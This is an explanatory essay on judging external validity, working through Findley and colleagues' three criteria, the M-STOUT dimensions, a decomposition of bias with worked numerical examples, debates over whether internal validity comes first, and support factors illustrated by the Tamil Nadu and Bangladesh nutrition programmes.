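# Judging whether results generalise from a sample to a wider population

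## Samples, populations and the three criteria

External validity is the extent to which an inference from a study's sample holds for a broader population or for a different target population. It matters wherever people study a few cases to learn about others, including in drug trials, opinion polls, evaluations of schools and aid programmes and, more recently, tests of artificial intelligence. Methodologists have worked on it since the 1940s, largely in separate literatures. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021), a review article for political scientists, sorts their advice into three criteria for judging a claim that goes beyond its sample. The terms behind these criteria are easiest to learn from a single trial.

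### One trial in one hospital

In 1976 Fortin and Kirouac published a randomised experiment from a single hospital in Montreal. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) uses it as a teaching case. Several nurses gave a brief course, consisting of a hospital tour and some basic facts about operations, to patients who were due to have elective abdominal or thoracic surgery within three weeks. After surgery, the researchers took ten measurements, including a scale of daily activities and a count of the painkillers that patients used. Suppose that random assignment produced two comparable groups, nobody dropped out, and the patients who took the course recovered better. A hospital director in another city still wouldn't know whether the course would help her own patients. They may arrive as emergencies, with no time for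 a tour, or may already have read everything the nurses would tell them. For either reason, the course might not help them even if the Montreal result is correct.

The patients who took part in Montreal are the sample. The accessible population, also called the sampling frame, is the group the researchers could draw them from: people waiting for those kinds of surgery at that hospital. The target population is the people, places, tasks or occasions that somebody wants to draw a conclusion about (Findley and colleagues also speak of a theoretical population). It depends on who is asking. For the director, it is next year's patients at her hospital. For a researcher with a theory of recovery, it may be surgical patients in general.

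The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, such as the average difference the course makes to the number of painkillers a patient takes in the week after surgery. A full statement of the estimand includes a population, because an average effect depends on which people it covers. The average effects in the sample (SATE), in the population sampled (PATE) and in a different target population (TATE) are separate quantities, and a flawless trial in Montreal guarantees a sound estimate of only the SATE.

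### Four kinds of validity

In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, the second chapter of the same book, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) distinguish four kinds of inference that a reader might draw from such a trial. Statistical conclusion validity concerns the correlation between treatment and outcome, which here means whether painkiller use differed between the two groups and how large and reliable the difference was. Internal validity is the extent to which a study correctly identifies cause and effect within its own sample, which here means whether the course produced the difference or it would have appeared anyway. Construct validity is the extent to which what researchers measured or administered matches the concepts it is supposed to represent. External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds for other people, places, versions of the treatment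 and measures of the outcome.

Construct validity and external validity are easy to confuse. Suppose that the facts about surgery helped the Montreal patients and the tour did nothing. Then "patient education" is too broad a name for the cause, and "information" would be better. An analyst might instead suspect that the name is too narrow, because the course worked by giving patients a sense of control and education is only one way to do that. Both are questions of construct validity, which concerns what to call the thing that happened to the patients already studied. External validity concerns whether it would happen again elsewhere. The two are connected because a wrong name for the cause leads people to repeat the wrong thing. In the first case, a hospital that copied the tour but left out the facts would see no benefit.

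The term ecological validity has no settled meaning, so it helps if writers define it. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), credits Shadish and colleagues with the view that ecological validity concerns whether a treatment looks artificial or out of place in a new context. But in a footnote, Shadish and colleagues trace the term to a method of choosing settings and participants that reflect the circumstances in which people will apply the result.

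### Why validity belongs to an inference

Researchers often call a study valid, or say that an experiment has internal validity. Shadish and colleagues also talk this way for convenience, but they consider it strictly wrong. They define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, which no design or method guarantees. Problems in a randomised experiment can make its conclusion less valid even though the design is still randomised. More patients may drop out of one group than the other, which undoes the random assignment. The sample may be too small to reveal the effect, the analyst may choose the wrong statistics, or sampling error may produce an estimate with the wrong sign.

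Another reason, more important for external validity, is that one study supports many inferences of differing strength. A reader of the Montreal trial might conclude that the course reduced painkiller use among those patients, that it would have done so in a neighbouring hospital the same year, or that patient education speeds recovery from surgery. The trial could establish the first conclusion but leave the last unresolved. A single verdict on the study cannot be right about all of them, and the complaint that a study lacks external validity is incomplete until the critic names the target.

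The same point applies to Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst accepted that Hans tapped out the answers, but showed that he was responding to subtle cues from the researchers around him about when to start and stop, so the tapping did not show that he could do arithmetic.

Validity is a property of inferences, so a design choice can strengthen one inference and weaken another. Standardising a treatment makes it clearer what the treatment was, but the result is then less informative about ordinary practice, where nobody standardises it. Recruiting more varied participants strengthens the inference to a wider population but makes the effect harder to detect.

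### How the terms developed

The idea that a good sample of people might not be enough goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. His *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (1956) argued for a shift from "systematic" to "representative" design, an argument he first circulated in 1947. In a passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) quotes, he objected to artificial experimental designs and asked psychologists to sample situations from a defined natural and cultural environment, just as they sample individuals from a defined population. On this view, an experimenter who shows one picture to a thousand people has a large sample of people but a sample of only one picture. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes two ways of achieving representative design: drawing stimuli at random from the environment,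 or constructing stimuli that preserve its properties. Robin Hogarth, writing for economists, blames notable experimental failures in psychology on the neglect of situations. He adds that a test in an abstract setting supports conclusions about abstract settings, which may have nothing to do with the circumstances of real economic actors.

Brunswik strongly influenced Donald Campbell, according to Findley and colleagues. In 1957 Campbell introduced the distinction between internal validity, which concerned whether the experimental stimulus made a difference in the specific instance, and external validity, which concerned how far the effect extends to other populations, settings and variables. He later recalled that students in the 1950s believed randomisation controlled every threat to validity, and that he wanted a name for the threats it did not control. Shadish and colleagues, including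 Campbell himself, point out that this memory cannot be literally correct, because his list of internal threats included attrition, which random assignment does not control.

In 1979, Cook and Campbell turned the two terms into four by separating statistical conclusion validity from internal validity and construct validity from external validity. Construct validity then mostly concerned treatments and measurements, while external validity concerned people, settings and times. The 2002 book applied both ideas to every element of a study. This change can confuse readers of the older literature, which does not treat whether a result holds for a different outcome measure as a question of external validity. The Incidental Economist's *Methods* counts 12 catalogued threats to validity in 1957, 33 in 1979 and 37 in 2002, but a list of threats does not explain what a good argument for generalising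 would contain.

*Designing evaluations of educational and social programs* (Cronbach, 1982) describes a study by its units, treatments, observations and settings. In the version that Shadish and colleagues present, lower-case *utos* stands for the actual people, treatments, measures and settings in the study. Capital *UTOS* stands for the domain about which the researcher asked the question, and *\*UTOS* for units, treatments, variables and settings that nobody observed directly. Shadish and colleagues warn that they have simplified the scheme and that Cronbach's own definitions were not always consistent. Cronbach gave time no letter of its own but treated it as part of the other elements, for example as the schedule of a treatment or the historical context of a setting.

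### Generalisability and transportability

A claim about a population *P*, based on a sample *S*, is one of generalisability if *S* is a subset of *P* (*S* ⊆ *P*) and one of transportability if it is not (*S* ⊄ *P*). Inferring from the Montreal patients to everyone on that hospital's waiting list involves generalisability, while inferring to the director's patients in another city involves transportability. Findley and colleagues, who take the terms from the recent statistical literature, complain that most social scientists conflate them.

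The definition does not depend on random selection. A few volunteers from the waiting list are still a subset of it, although a poor guide to the rest. The distinction is whether better sampling could, in principle, solve the problem. The Montreal researchers could have drawn patients from their list at random, or enrolled everyone on it. But no sample from that list would have included a patient of the other hospital, so the director needs some further reason to think that the two groups respond alike.

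Neither generalisability nor transportability implies a move from a small group to a larger one. Cronbach gave the example of a study comparing groups of pupils at private and public schools, where a parent wants to know which kind of school would be better for one particular child. Even if the child belongs to the population the researchers sampled, the parent's inference counts as transportability under the subset test, because a sample of hundreds is not a subset of a target with one member. This is awkward, since the study was about children like her and may have included her, which suggests generalisability. But it is defensible, because the study estimates an average, and this child could do worse at the kind of school where the group does better on average.

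Claims are harder to classify when the sample and the target population come from different times. Suppose a researcher samples villages in 2000 and makes a claim about all villages in the same country in 2020. If the members of the population are villages, the sample is a subset and the claim is one of generalisability. But if each member is a village at a particular date, the target includes no observations from 2000, so the claim is one of transportability. *Knowledge Decays*, a paper on "temporal validity", supports the second, stricter reading. It argues that the conditions for carrying knowledge from some contexts to a new one cannot hold once a researcher takes the passage of time seriously, but concedes that other sources of error are more pressing for most questions in social science.

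Findley and colleagues observe, however, that the target of any inference lies in some future state. If the subset test is so strict that every change of date counts, almost every claim of practical interest becomes one of transportability, and only statements about the past remain claims of generalisability. A workable answer is to list the respects in which sample and target can differ and apply the test to each separately. We could then say, for instance, that a claim generalises over villages and transports over time.

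### The six dimensions of M-STOUT

Findley and colleagues extend Cronbach's four letters to six, M-STOUT: mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units and time. They explain the list with two stylised studies. Study A is a survey experiment in Liberia in 2000 on whether an economic aid programme raises social trust. The programme works through a village council for community-driven development, a form of aid in which residents help decide how to spend the money. Study B is a statistical regression that relates aid projects to indicators of social trust across African countries from 2000 to 2020. The last column of the table lists places where a reader might want to apply a result.

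| Dimension | Study A | Study B | Possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Women's empowerment | Not applicable | Youth empowerment |
| Settings | Survey experiment in Liberia | Regression across African countries over time | Field experiment in Guinea |
| Treatments | Community-driven development projects | Any aid projects | Direct budget support |
| Outcomes | Trust as respondents report it | Trust questions in the World Values Survey | Behaviour in a trust game |
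| Units | Villagers | Whole countries in Africa | Residents of counties |
| Time | 2000 | 2000–2020 | 2020 |

Units are the people or things under study, and most researchers think of them first. A common check compares the sample's summary statistics with those of the population. Settings are the environments that generate the data. They include both the country and the kind of research, since a survey experiment and a field experiment put people in different situations. Units and settings can overlap. The table lists Guinea under settings, while the accompanying discussion gives "individuals in Guinea" as an example of different units. Which category a change is put in matters little as long as it is not overlooked.

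Two treatments that are both called "aid" can differ more than the shared label suggests. Direct budget support goes to a government, and villagers may never learn that it arrived, whereas a village council brings them together in person. Outcomes can differ in a similar way. A respondent who tells an interviewer that most people can be trusted may behave differently in a game where trusting a stranger costs money. Generalising across treatments or outcomes is therefore partly a question of construct validity, because the variable in the study has to match the concept in the wider claim.

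Time gets less attention than the others. Drawing on a manuscript by K. Munger, Findley and colleagues explain that a researcher who ignores time makes three assumptions: effects stay the same, including for relevant subgroups; the make-up of the population stays the same; and researchers can already identify and measure every relevant confounder, meaning a factor that distorts the comparison between treated and untreated groups. None of these assumptions is safe over a twenty-year period in Liberia.

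The mechanism is the process by which aid produces trust. Researchers cannot choose it as they can choose a village, a questionnaire or a year. It heads the list because, for Findley and colleagues, an inference is credible only if the mechanism can operate across the other five dimensions. Suppose that the Liberian council built trust by giving women a say in village affairs, and that a project in Guinea raises trust by the same amount, but does so by giving responsibilities to young people. The Liberian result has not generalised to Guinea, even though the effects are the same size, because a different process produced the effect there.

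### Changing one dimension, and changing two

Findley and colleagues consider it equally feasible to generalise the Liberian result to the same survey experiment in a different year or to a survey experiment with a different measure of social trust. They add that this does not mean the result holds when both change, as in a 2020 experiment with a different measure, because time and outcome interact.

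Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Put both measures of trust on a scale of 100 points. In 2000 the programme raises self-reported trust by 10 points and trust in the game by 10 points. By 2020 it no longer builds any trust, but villagers have sat through two decades of surveys and those in the programme have learnt which answers aid agencies like to hear. Self-reported trust therefore still rises by 10 points, and behaviour in the game does not change at all. A researcher who altered only the year would see the old result, and so would one who altered only the measure. Altering both gives zero. In general:

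effect (2020, game) = effect (2000, self-report) + change due to the year alone + change due to the measure alone + interaction

With the numbers above, this is 0 = 10 + 0 + 0 − 10. Experiments that vary one dimension at a time estimate the middle two terms, but even knowing those terms exactly would not tell us the interaction.

Findley and colleagues advise changing time or outcome, but not both. That would be too strong as a rule for every study. If a researcher has good grounds for thinking that two dimensions do not interact, changing both adds no risk beyond that of the two separate changes. But the researcher needs such grounds for each combination, and six dimensions allow 57 combinations of two or more, compared with six single changes.

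Ordinary questions tend to fall among the 57. Shadish and colleagues imagine someone reading about the effect of Head Start, an American preschool programme, on the later reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s. The reader wonders whether a programme with partly overlapping goals would raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas if it began tomorrow. Setting, treatment, outcome, units and time all change at once. Nobody can run an experiment for every combination, so any answer about Dallas has to rest partly on argument, and the three criteria are standards for judging that argument.

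### The three criteria

Model utility is the usefulness of the model that organises the inference and explains why the result holds. Scope plausibility is how plausibly the researchers selected and developed the sample's dimensions and their counterparts in the population. Specification credibility is how defensible the theory, design and estimation behind the wider inference are. Roughly, model utility concerns mechanisms, scope plausibility concerns context, and specification credibility concerns how a researcher has set out both.

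A result need not hold everywhere. Findley and colleagues accept a study of Malawi that applies to only two other countries, provided that its authors say so accurately and that studies of the United States face the same scrutiny. Current practice falls well short of this. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 randomly chosen articles from 12 social science journals and found that roughly 65 per cent mentioned external validity directly or indirectly. Very few gave it a dedicated discussion, and those that did drew limited and sometimes inaccurate conclusions.

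The framework is designed for causal claims in social science, in which a treatment, such as an aid programme, changes an outcome, such as trust. Breen and Pan (2025), writing for sociologists, stress that external validity also matters for non-causal research. For example, a survey that estimates how many Liberians trust their neighbours has units, a setting, an outcome and a date, and readers may want to extend its results to Guinea or to next year. However, it has no treatment and may have no proposed mechanism. Anyone who applies the three criteria to such a claim first has to work out which parts of M-STOUT have a counterpart in it.

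## Why an unrepresentative sample can mislead as much as a flawed comparison

A randomised trial can measure an effect correctly in its sample and still give a badly wrong figure for the population. We can use simple algebra to put this error on the same scale as the error from comparing groups that differed from the start, and then compare the two in a given case.

### Three average effects

In the earlier example of an aid programme for villages, each village would have a level of social trust *Y*(1) if it took part and *Y*(0) if it did not. The programme's effect on that village is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Researchers cannot observe both levels for the same village at the same time, so they use averages over groups of villages instead.

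The sample average treatment effect (SATE) is the average effect across the villages in the study. The population average treatment effect (PATE) is the average across the whole population those villages came from, and the target average treatment effect (TATE) is the average across a different population, such as the villages of a neighbouring country. A claim of generalisability therefore requires the PATE and a claim of transportability requires the TATE, although Findley and colleagues note that many writers use "generalisability" and "transportability" interchangeably.

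### Four sources of bias

The simplest estimate is a difference in means: average trust in the villages that had the programme, minus average trust in those that did not. Leaving chance variation aside, Findley and colleagues break it down as follows:

estimate = population effect + assignment selection bias + within-sample effect heterogeneity + sample selection bias + variable selection bias

Here "population effect" means the PATE or the TATE, depending on the claim. Assignment selection bias and within-sample effect heterogeneity are failures of internal validity, while sample selection bias and variable selection bias are failures of external validity.

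Assignment selection bias is the difference in trust that the two groups would have shown if neither had received the programme. If an agency sends aid to villages where trust is low, those villages may still show less trust than the others afterwards, even though the aid increased it.

Within-sample effect heterogeneity arises when the programme works better in one group than it would have in the other. Suppose low-trust villages also have unrepresentative political institutions, which weaken the effect of aid. If the aid went mainly to these villages, the comparison mainly reflects its weak effect there and understates the average effect across the sample. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, which removes both biases and gives an unbiased estimate of the SATE.

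Sample selection bias is the gap between the SATE and the population effect. To derive it, let *w* be the share of the population that is in the sample, *a* the average effect among those included and *b* the average effect among those left out. Then:

SATE = *a*

PATE = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

sample selection bias = SATE − PATE = *a* − *wa* − (1 − *w*)*b* = (1 − *w*)(*a* − *b*)

The bias equals the share of the population left out of the sample, multiplied by the difference in average effect between those included and those left out. It disappears if the sample includes everyone or if the average effect is the same in both groups. Random sampling would, on average, make the effects in the two groups equal.

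Variable selection bias arises when the treatment or outcome in the study differs from the one of interest. It equals the population effect for the variables studied minus the population effect for the variables of interest. If the programme raises self-reported trust by 0.10 and trusting behaviour by 0.02, a researcher who uses the self-reports to draw conclusions about behaviour has a bias of 0.08. Findley and colleagues reverse this subtraction in their main text, but the sum only works in the order given here, which their appendix uses. When both the treatment and the outcome differ, they see no obvious way to divide the bias between them.

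Of the six M-STOUT dimensions, settings, units and time mainly lead to sample selection bias, and treatments and outcomes to variable selection bias. The formula has no term for mechanisms. It captures only errors in the size of an effect, so it shows no bias if aid raises trust by the same amount in Liberia and Guinea through different processes, even if the explanation for the effect is wrong.

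### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher runs a randomised trial in one fifth of a country's villages, which an aid agency has picked because it expects the programme to do well there. The programme raises trust by 0.30 in these villages and would raise it by 0.05 in the rest, measured in standard deviations of a trust index. The measures are the right ones and the trial has no internal flaws. Then:

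PATE = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

sample selection bias = 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.20

The trial gives an estimate of 0.30, three times the true population effect. Interviewing ten times as many people in the same villages would make the estimate more precise, but it would still centre on 0.30.

A second researcher draws a representative sample of villages but does not control who gets the aid. The aid went to villages where trust was already a little higher, which adds an assignment selection bias of 0.08 and brings the estimate to 0.18. Despite the confounding, this estimate is much closer to the truth than the randomised trial's. If the programme were worth its cost only when the effect exceeded 0.20, a government relying on the trial would expand it by mistake, while one relying on the confounded study would not.

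Which study is more accurate depends on how far the effect in the villages left out of the trial differs from 0.30. Those villages are four fifths of the total, so the trial's error is 0.8 times that difference. The trial is therefore more accurate whenever the difference is less than 0.10, because 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. If the effect in those villages were 0.25, the PATE would be 0.26 and the trial would be off by only 0.04.

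An unusual sample misleads only if it differs from the population in traits that change the treatment's effect. *Weight a Minute* (2025), a simulation study, considers target populations ranging from a patient registry to the general population of the United States. When the treatment had the same effect on everyone, the trial's average effect was an unbiased estimate for every target population. Bias appeared only when the effect varied with traits that were more or less common in the trial than in the target population. In a trial of aid, a sample of unusually poor villages is therefore a problem only if poverty changes the aid's effect. Comparing the average characteristics of the sample and the population can raise a false alarm about poverty, and it can also miss an unrecorded trait that does change the effect.

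### When the sample lies outside the target

The formula for sample selection bias needs at least some members of the target population to be in the sample. If the sample is Liberian and the target is Guinea, no Guinean village took part, so there is no average effect "among those included" to put into the formula. The derivation that Findley and colleagues give also divides by the share of the population sampled, which is now zero. They use the same symbol for both kinds of claim, but for transportability the gap has to be written directly:

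external gap = SATE − TATE

*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) defines the SATE as the average effect inside the trial and the TATE as the average effect among people outside it. If the effect is 0.30 in the sample and 0.05 in Guinea, the gap is 0.25. The gap was 0.20 in the worked example because the population there included the sampled villages, which made up a fifth of it and pulled its average towards their own.

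Internal and external bias aren't always easy to separate in real studies. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* gives the example of a study that recruits different populations for its treatment and control groups, neither of which matches the target population. These differences distort the comparison and also make the participants a poor guide to the target population. The proposed solution is to write a short protocol for an idealised version of the study, with the population, comparison and outcome the researchers planned but no internal flaws. Any remaining difference between the idealised study and the target question is external bias.

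*Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) divides the bias in each outcome, such as the cost of a treatment, into internal and external parts. But when a model combines costs and effectiveness, its overall bias is not simply the sum of the biases in each.

### Is one kind of bias worse?

Findley and colleagues conclude that there is no reason, before looking at a particular case, to think internal bias more harmful than external bias. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

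1. What we want to know is the effect in a population, and the sample matters only as a guide to it.
2. The error in the estimate is the sum of the four biases.
3. A bias of a given size moves the estimate equally far, whichever of the four it is.
4. No research design settles in advance which bias will be largest. Randomisation removes the internal biases and puts no limit on the external ones. A representative sample with the right variables does the reverse.

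Premises 2 and 3 are a matter of algebra, and they imply that removing one bias can make an estimate worse. Suppose that a study of the agency's favoured villages had an assignment selection bias of −0.15 as well as its sample selection bias of +0.20. Its estimate would be 0.15, only 0.05 too high. Randomising the aid would remove the negative bias and raise the estimate to 0.30, which is 0.20 too high. Researchers cannot count on biases offsetting each other, but the example shows that better internal validity does not guarantee a more accurate estimate for the population.

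Premise 1 holds for most policy questions but not for all research. A psychologist who wants to show that an effect can occur needs only one sample in which it does, and Findley and colleagues accept that the sample average treatment effect (SATE) is sometimes of interest in itself.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* supports premise 4. It warns against inferring how biased a study is from its design alone, unless there is evidence about which biases matter most in that field, and adds that studies of any design may lack external validity. A specialist might well have such evidence, for example that confounding in her field is usually severe and effects vary little from place to place. She would then be right to trust a narrow experiment over a broad survey. This is consistent with the argument,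 which is only that she could not know this without looking at the evidence.

Internal biases are still easier to deal with in practice, because a researcher can often assign a treatment at random, which gives her reason to expect them to be close to zero. She has no equally dependable way to remove the bias from an unrepresentative sample when the target population is in another country or in the future. That is a good reason to fix the comparison when she can, but doing so doesn't reduce the bias from the sample.

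### Does internal validity come first?

Many methodologists hold that internal validity has priority, so a confounded study has no finding to generalise. Campbell called internal validity the "basic minimum" in 1957. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2003 that it comes first both in time and in the order of knowledge, because it makes little sense to ask whether a result holds outside an experiment until we are confident that it holds inside.

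Persson and Wallin (2012), in *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity*, draw one of their three objections from research on overconfidence. Psychologists asked people questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, then asked how sure they were of their answers on a scale from 50 to 100 per cent. People's average confidence was higher than the share of questions they got right. But the effect disappeared when researchers drew the questions at random from a representative environment, because the original questions had been harder than the ones people usually meet. The scale also contributed to the effect, since somebody who is guessing is right half the time and cannot report less than 50 per cent confidence. Psychologists could not tell what they had found in the laboratory until they compared its questions with those people meet outside it.

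Another objection is that experimenters can misinterpret what they measure. In experiments on perception, the range of stimuli affects how far apart people judge two of them to be, and people arrive with their own expectations about that range. An experimenter unaware of those expectations may mistake the responses for a direct record of perception. The remaining objection is that, on the accounts of causation given by Hume, Kant and Mill, a causal claim about one case has implications for others, so a relation that fails elsewhere was not causal in the experiment either.

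The objection from causation is the weakest of the three, because a defender of priority can reject the accounts of causation it relies on. The sample average treatment effect is an average over particular villages and implies nothing about any others. The psychological cases are more persuasive, but they don't quite refute Campbell. Persson and Wallin accept that the early overconfidence experiments were internally valid in one sense, because the questions reliably produced the answers. The mistake was to call the result a general tendency towards overconfidence, which is a failure of both construct and external validity.

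The worked example challenges the priority view more directly. The confounded study did not give an unbiased estimate of any effect, even in its own sample, but its figure was the better guide to the population. So researchers can learn about the PATE without an unbiased estimate of the SATE. A reader still needs some reason to think that the confounding was small, and finding one takes the same kind of reasoning that internal validity requires. The priority view is right that nobody can ignore internal bias, but it goes too far in claiming that researchers must eliminate it before they ask about the population.

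Many researchers also believe that internal and external validity trade off against each other. *Why a Trade-Off?* (2010) examines whether this is compatible with the belief that internal validity is a prerequisite for external validity. Both beliefs can be true if external validity requires a minimum level of internal validity and the trade-off begins above that minimum, but this is a weaker position than the one Guala states.

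### Starting from the target

In *Against external validity*, the philosopher Julian Reiss (2018) argues that asking whether a result is externally valid encourages bad reasoning. The question suggests that researchers must first establish a claim in a model system, such as laboratory animals or trial participants, and then extend it to the target. Reiss replies that they can often study the target itself. They usually study a model instead because they can experiment on it but not on the target.

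Reiss compares studying a target directly with taking a detour through a model. Let *p* be the probability that a claim about the target is true after the best direct study of it. Let *q* be the probability that the corresponding claim about the model is true after an experiment, and *r* the probability that what is true of the model is also true of the target. The detour is worthwhile only if *rq* > *p*. If *r* is 0.85 and *p* is 0.70, *q* has to exceed about 0.82. Reiss regards these numbers as favourable to the detour.

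The condition is too strict, because a claim can be true of the target even if it is false of the model. Suppose a claim that is false of the model has a 0.30 probability of being true of the target. The probability of the target claim, inferred from the model, is then 0.85*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.70 once *q* is above about 0.73. Researchers can also combine evidence from the model with evidence from the target. Even so, Reiss is right that a near-perfect experiment cannot make up for a weak link to the target. If *q* is 0.99 but *r* is only 0.50, the experiment contributes little.

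His deeper complaint is about "foundationalism", the idea that some methods are reliable in themselves and that their results justify other beliefs. Real randomised trials depend on much background knowledge. Somebody has to check that the groups were balanced, that participants did not discover which treatment they were getting, that the control group did not get the treatment elsewhere, and that people did not drop out for reasons connected with the outcome.

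Reiss would start with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence it needs. Some evidence is a pattern we should expect if the hypothesis is true. Other evidence rules out rival explanations, and the hypothesis becomes better justified as more of the important rivals are ruled out. In one of his examples from cancer research, mice and rats exposed to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, developed angiosarcoma of the liver, and researchers later found the same cancer in exposed humans. Liver cancer in general has many causes, including alcohol and hepatitis, but angiosarcoma is so rare that these could hardly explain its link with vinyl chloride. Researchers knew from the animal experiments which cancer to look for, and then used the human data to rule out the alternatives.

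This is a good account of how to reason about vinyl chloride, but it does not remove the need to consider external validity. Reiss also counts animal experiments as evidence about humans, relying on a principle from the International Agency for Research on Cancer that every known human carcinogen that has had adequate animal testing has caused cancer in at least one species. Applying this principle to a new chemical means generalising from the carcinogens already known. Reiss himself says only that his approach needs little consideration of external validity. His argument does count against the priority view, since researchers could use the human evidence on vinyl chloride without first having proof in another system. It does not affect the bias formula, because studying the target directly is one way to avoid sample selection bias.

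### What a causal claim assumes

Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, reject the view that internal validity takes priority, but for a different reason. They write a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where γ is the conditions under which the claim holds. They then ask which assumptions would make such a claim follow logically from a study.

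Their main example is an imaginary trial in Riverside County, California. The court sends postcards to people who have received a summons for jury service. Half get an ordinary reminder, while the other half read that failing to appear could mean a fine or imprisonment. The warning raises turnout by 10 per cent, and the researchers announce that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout". They repeat the trial in Orange County, which is richer, and find no effect. The announcement could be wrong in four ways:

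- The cause could have the wrong name. The warning was also longer than the reminder, and perhaps the length made the difference.
- The relation might not be causal. By chance or poor design, people who already planned to attend may have received more of the warnings.
- The effect could have the wrong name. The court's records may count people whom it excused from service as having turned up.
- The conditions could be too broad. The warning may work only in certain communities.

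Internal validity protects only against the mistake about causation. Esterling and colleagues point out that a researcher who relied on it alone could conclude only that whatever she did affected whatever she measured, at that time and place. To draw a conclusion about enforcement messages, she has to assume that the postcard's effect came from the threat and not from its length, tone or official wording. Every postcard combined these features, so the trial cannot separate their effects, however large it is. She also has to assume which local conditions matter before she can say anything about jurors beyond Riverside. The imaginary researchers make another assumption about conditions when they infer from the second trial that wealth suppresses the effect, because two counties can differ in many ways besides wealth.

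The claim therefore follows only if the assumptions about internal, construct and external validity all hold, so none has priority over the others. *Three Faces of Validity* (2021), an earlier blog post on the argument, makes the same point with the example of a perfect trial in one dormitory, which might find that caffeine disrupts sleep only because a recent earthquake had put the students on edge.

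Neither this argument nor the bias formula gives priority to internal validity. In the formula, a small bias causes a small error and biases in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas in a logical argument one false assumption is enough to undermine the conclusion, and a second does not repair it. For example, the confounded village study's estimate of 0.18 is closer to the population effect than the trial's 0.30, so it is more useful for estimating how much the programme would increase trust. But the study does not establish that aid causes trust, because some or all of the difference between the villages could have existed before the aid arrived. The argument requires all three kinds of assumption, but this does not show which is most likely to be false or which a researcher should investigate first.

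### How rarely researchers examine the question

Most published work gives readers little help in judging external bias. Findley and colleagues found that about 65 per cent of articles in leading political science, economics, psychology and sociology journals mention external validity, but very few discuss it properly.

Egami and Hartman (2022), in *Elements of external validity*, applied a stricter test to articles published in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019. They found a formal analysis of external validity in the main text of 11 per cent of experimental studies and 13 per cent of observational studies that made causal claims. None discussed the conditions under which generalisation would be credible. The count covers only one journal in one discipline, so it isn't evidence about other fields, such as medicine. But the two percentages are similar, which fits a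 complaint by Findley and colleagues that researchers who use observational data are falsely reassured by assuming that studying the real world makes their results general.

A shortage of data is only part of the explanation. Egami and Hartman also found that more than 80 per cent of the experiments in the same journal and period included some variation in populations, treatments, outcomes or contexts. Many researchers therefore had evidence on whether their results held across at least one of these, but did not formally analyse it for that purpose.

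## Model utility: whether the explanation behind a result can carry over

The bias formula has no term for mechanisms, so it is little help to someone who has a result from one place and must guess what will happen in another. She also needs an account of why the result occurred. Model utility concerns how useful that account is, and Findley and colleagues divide it into three components:

- The inference rests on a mechanism and not on a particular estimate.
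- The researcher states the causal principle, meaning how the effect depends on the cause and on the circumstances around it.
- The description of the mechanism is at a useful level of abstraction, so that a reader can tell which cases belong together.

### Necessary, sufficient and INUS conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. Being asleep is necessary for being woken up, but not sufficient. A bucket of cold water is sufficient but not necessary, since other things wake people too. Setting a phone alarm is neither, because the battery may run out, and people with no alarm may wake to a crying baby.

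Most causes that interest social scientists resemble the alarm. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie introduced the term INUS condition for them: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The alarm is insufficient alone. Suppose that it always works if the battery is charged and the volume is up. The three together are then sufficient, and the alarm is a necessary part of the combination, because a loud, charged phone with no alarm set wakes nobody. But the combination is unnecessary, because the baby would do just as well. The battery and the volume are support factors, a term from Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie for circumstances that must be present for a cause to produce its effect. In short:

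woken = (alarm and support factors) or baby

This structure explains why a point estimate from one group can be badly wrong for another. Setting an alarm makes a difference only to people who have the support factors and no baby to wake them, so the average effect in any group is the share of such people. Suppose that 80 per cent of a group keep their phones charged and audible, and that a baby would wake a quarter of those anyway. The effect is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. In a group of new parents with the same phone habits, babies would wake nine out of ten, and the effect is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The alarm works the same way in both groups, so a researcher could predict the effect among the new parents by keeping the structure and looking up the two shares for that group, but not by reusing the figure of 0.60.

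That is the case for the first component, but the size of an effect still matters, because a government has to know whether a programme is worth its cost. (How much estimates vary between studies in practice falls under specification credibility.) The size in a new place, though, depends on how common the support factors are there, and nobody can check that without knowing what the factors are.

### Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

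The standard example of a missing support factor is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. According to Hardie and Cartwright (2012) in *Evidence alone is not enough*, mothers in poor families with badly nourished children received food, or money for food, and lessons in how to use it. Nutritional standards rose. In *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, a World Bank discussion paper, Heaver (2002) counts the programme among the very few anywhere that have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period.

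In 1995 the World Bank began a similar programme in Bangladesh, again combining food with education for mothers. According to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012), the Bank used the Tamil Nadu design as a blueprint and made little effort to adapt it. Hardie and Cartwright say that nothing happened. They attribute the different result to who controls the food. In Tamil Nadu the mother runs the household and decides who eats what, but in Bangladesh her mother-in-law does. *Making your policy work for you*, a report of a talk by Cartwright, adds that men in Bangladesh obtain the household's food. The programme had therefore given food and education to someone with little say over what the child ate.

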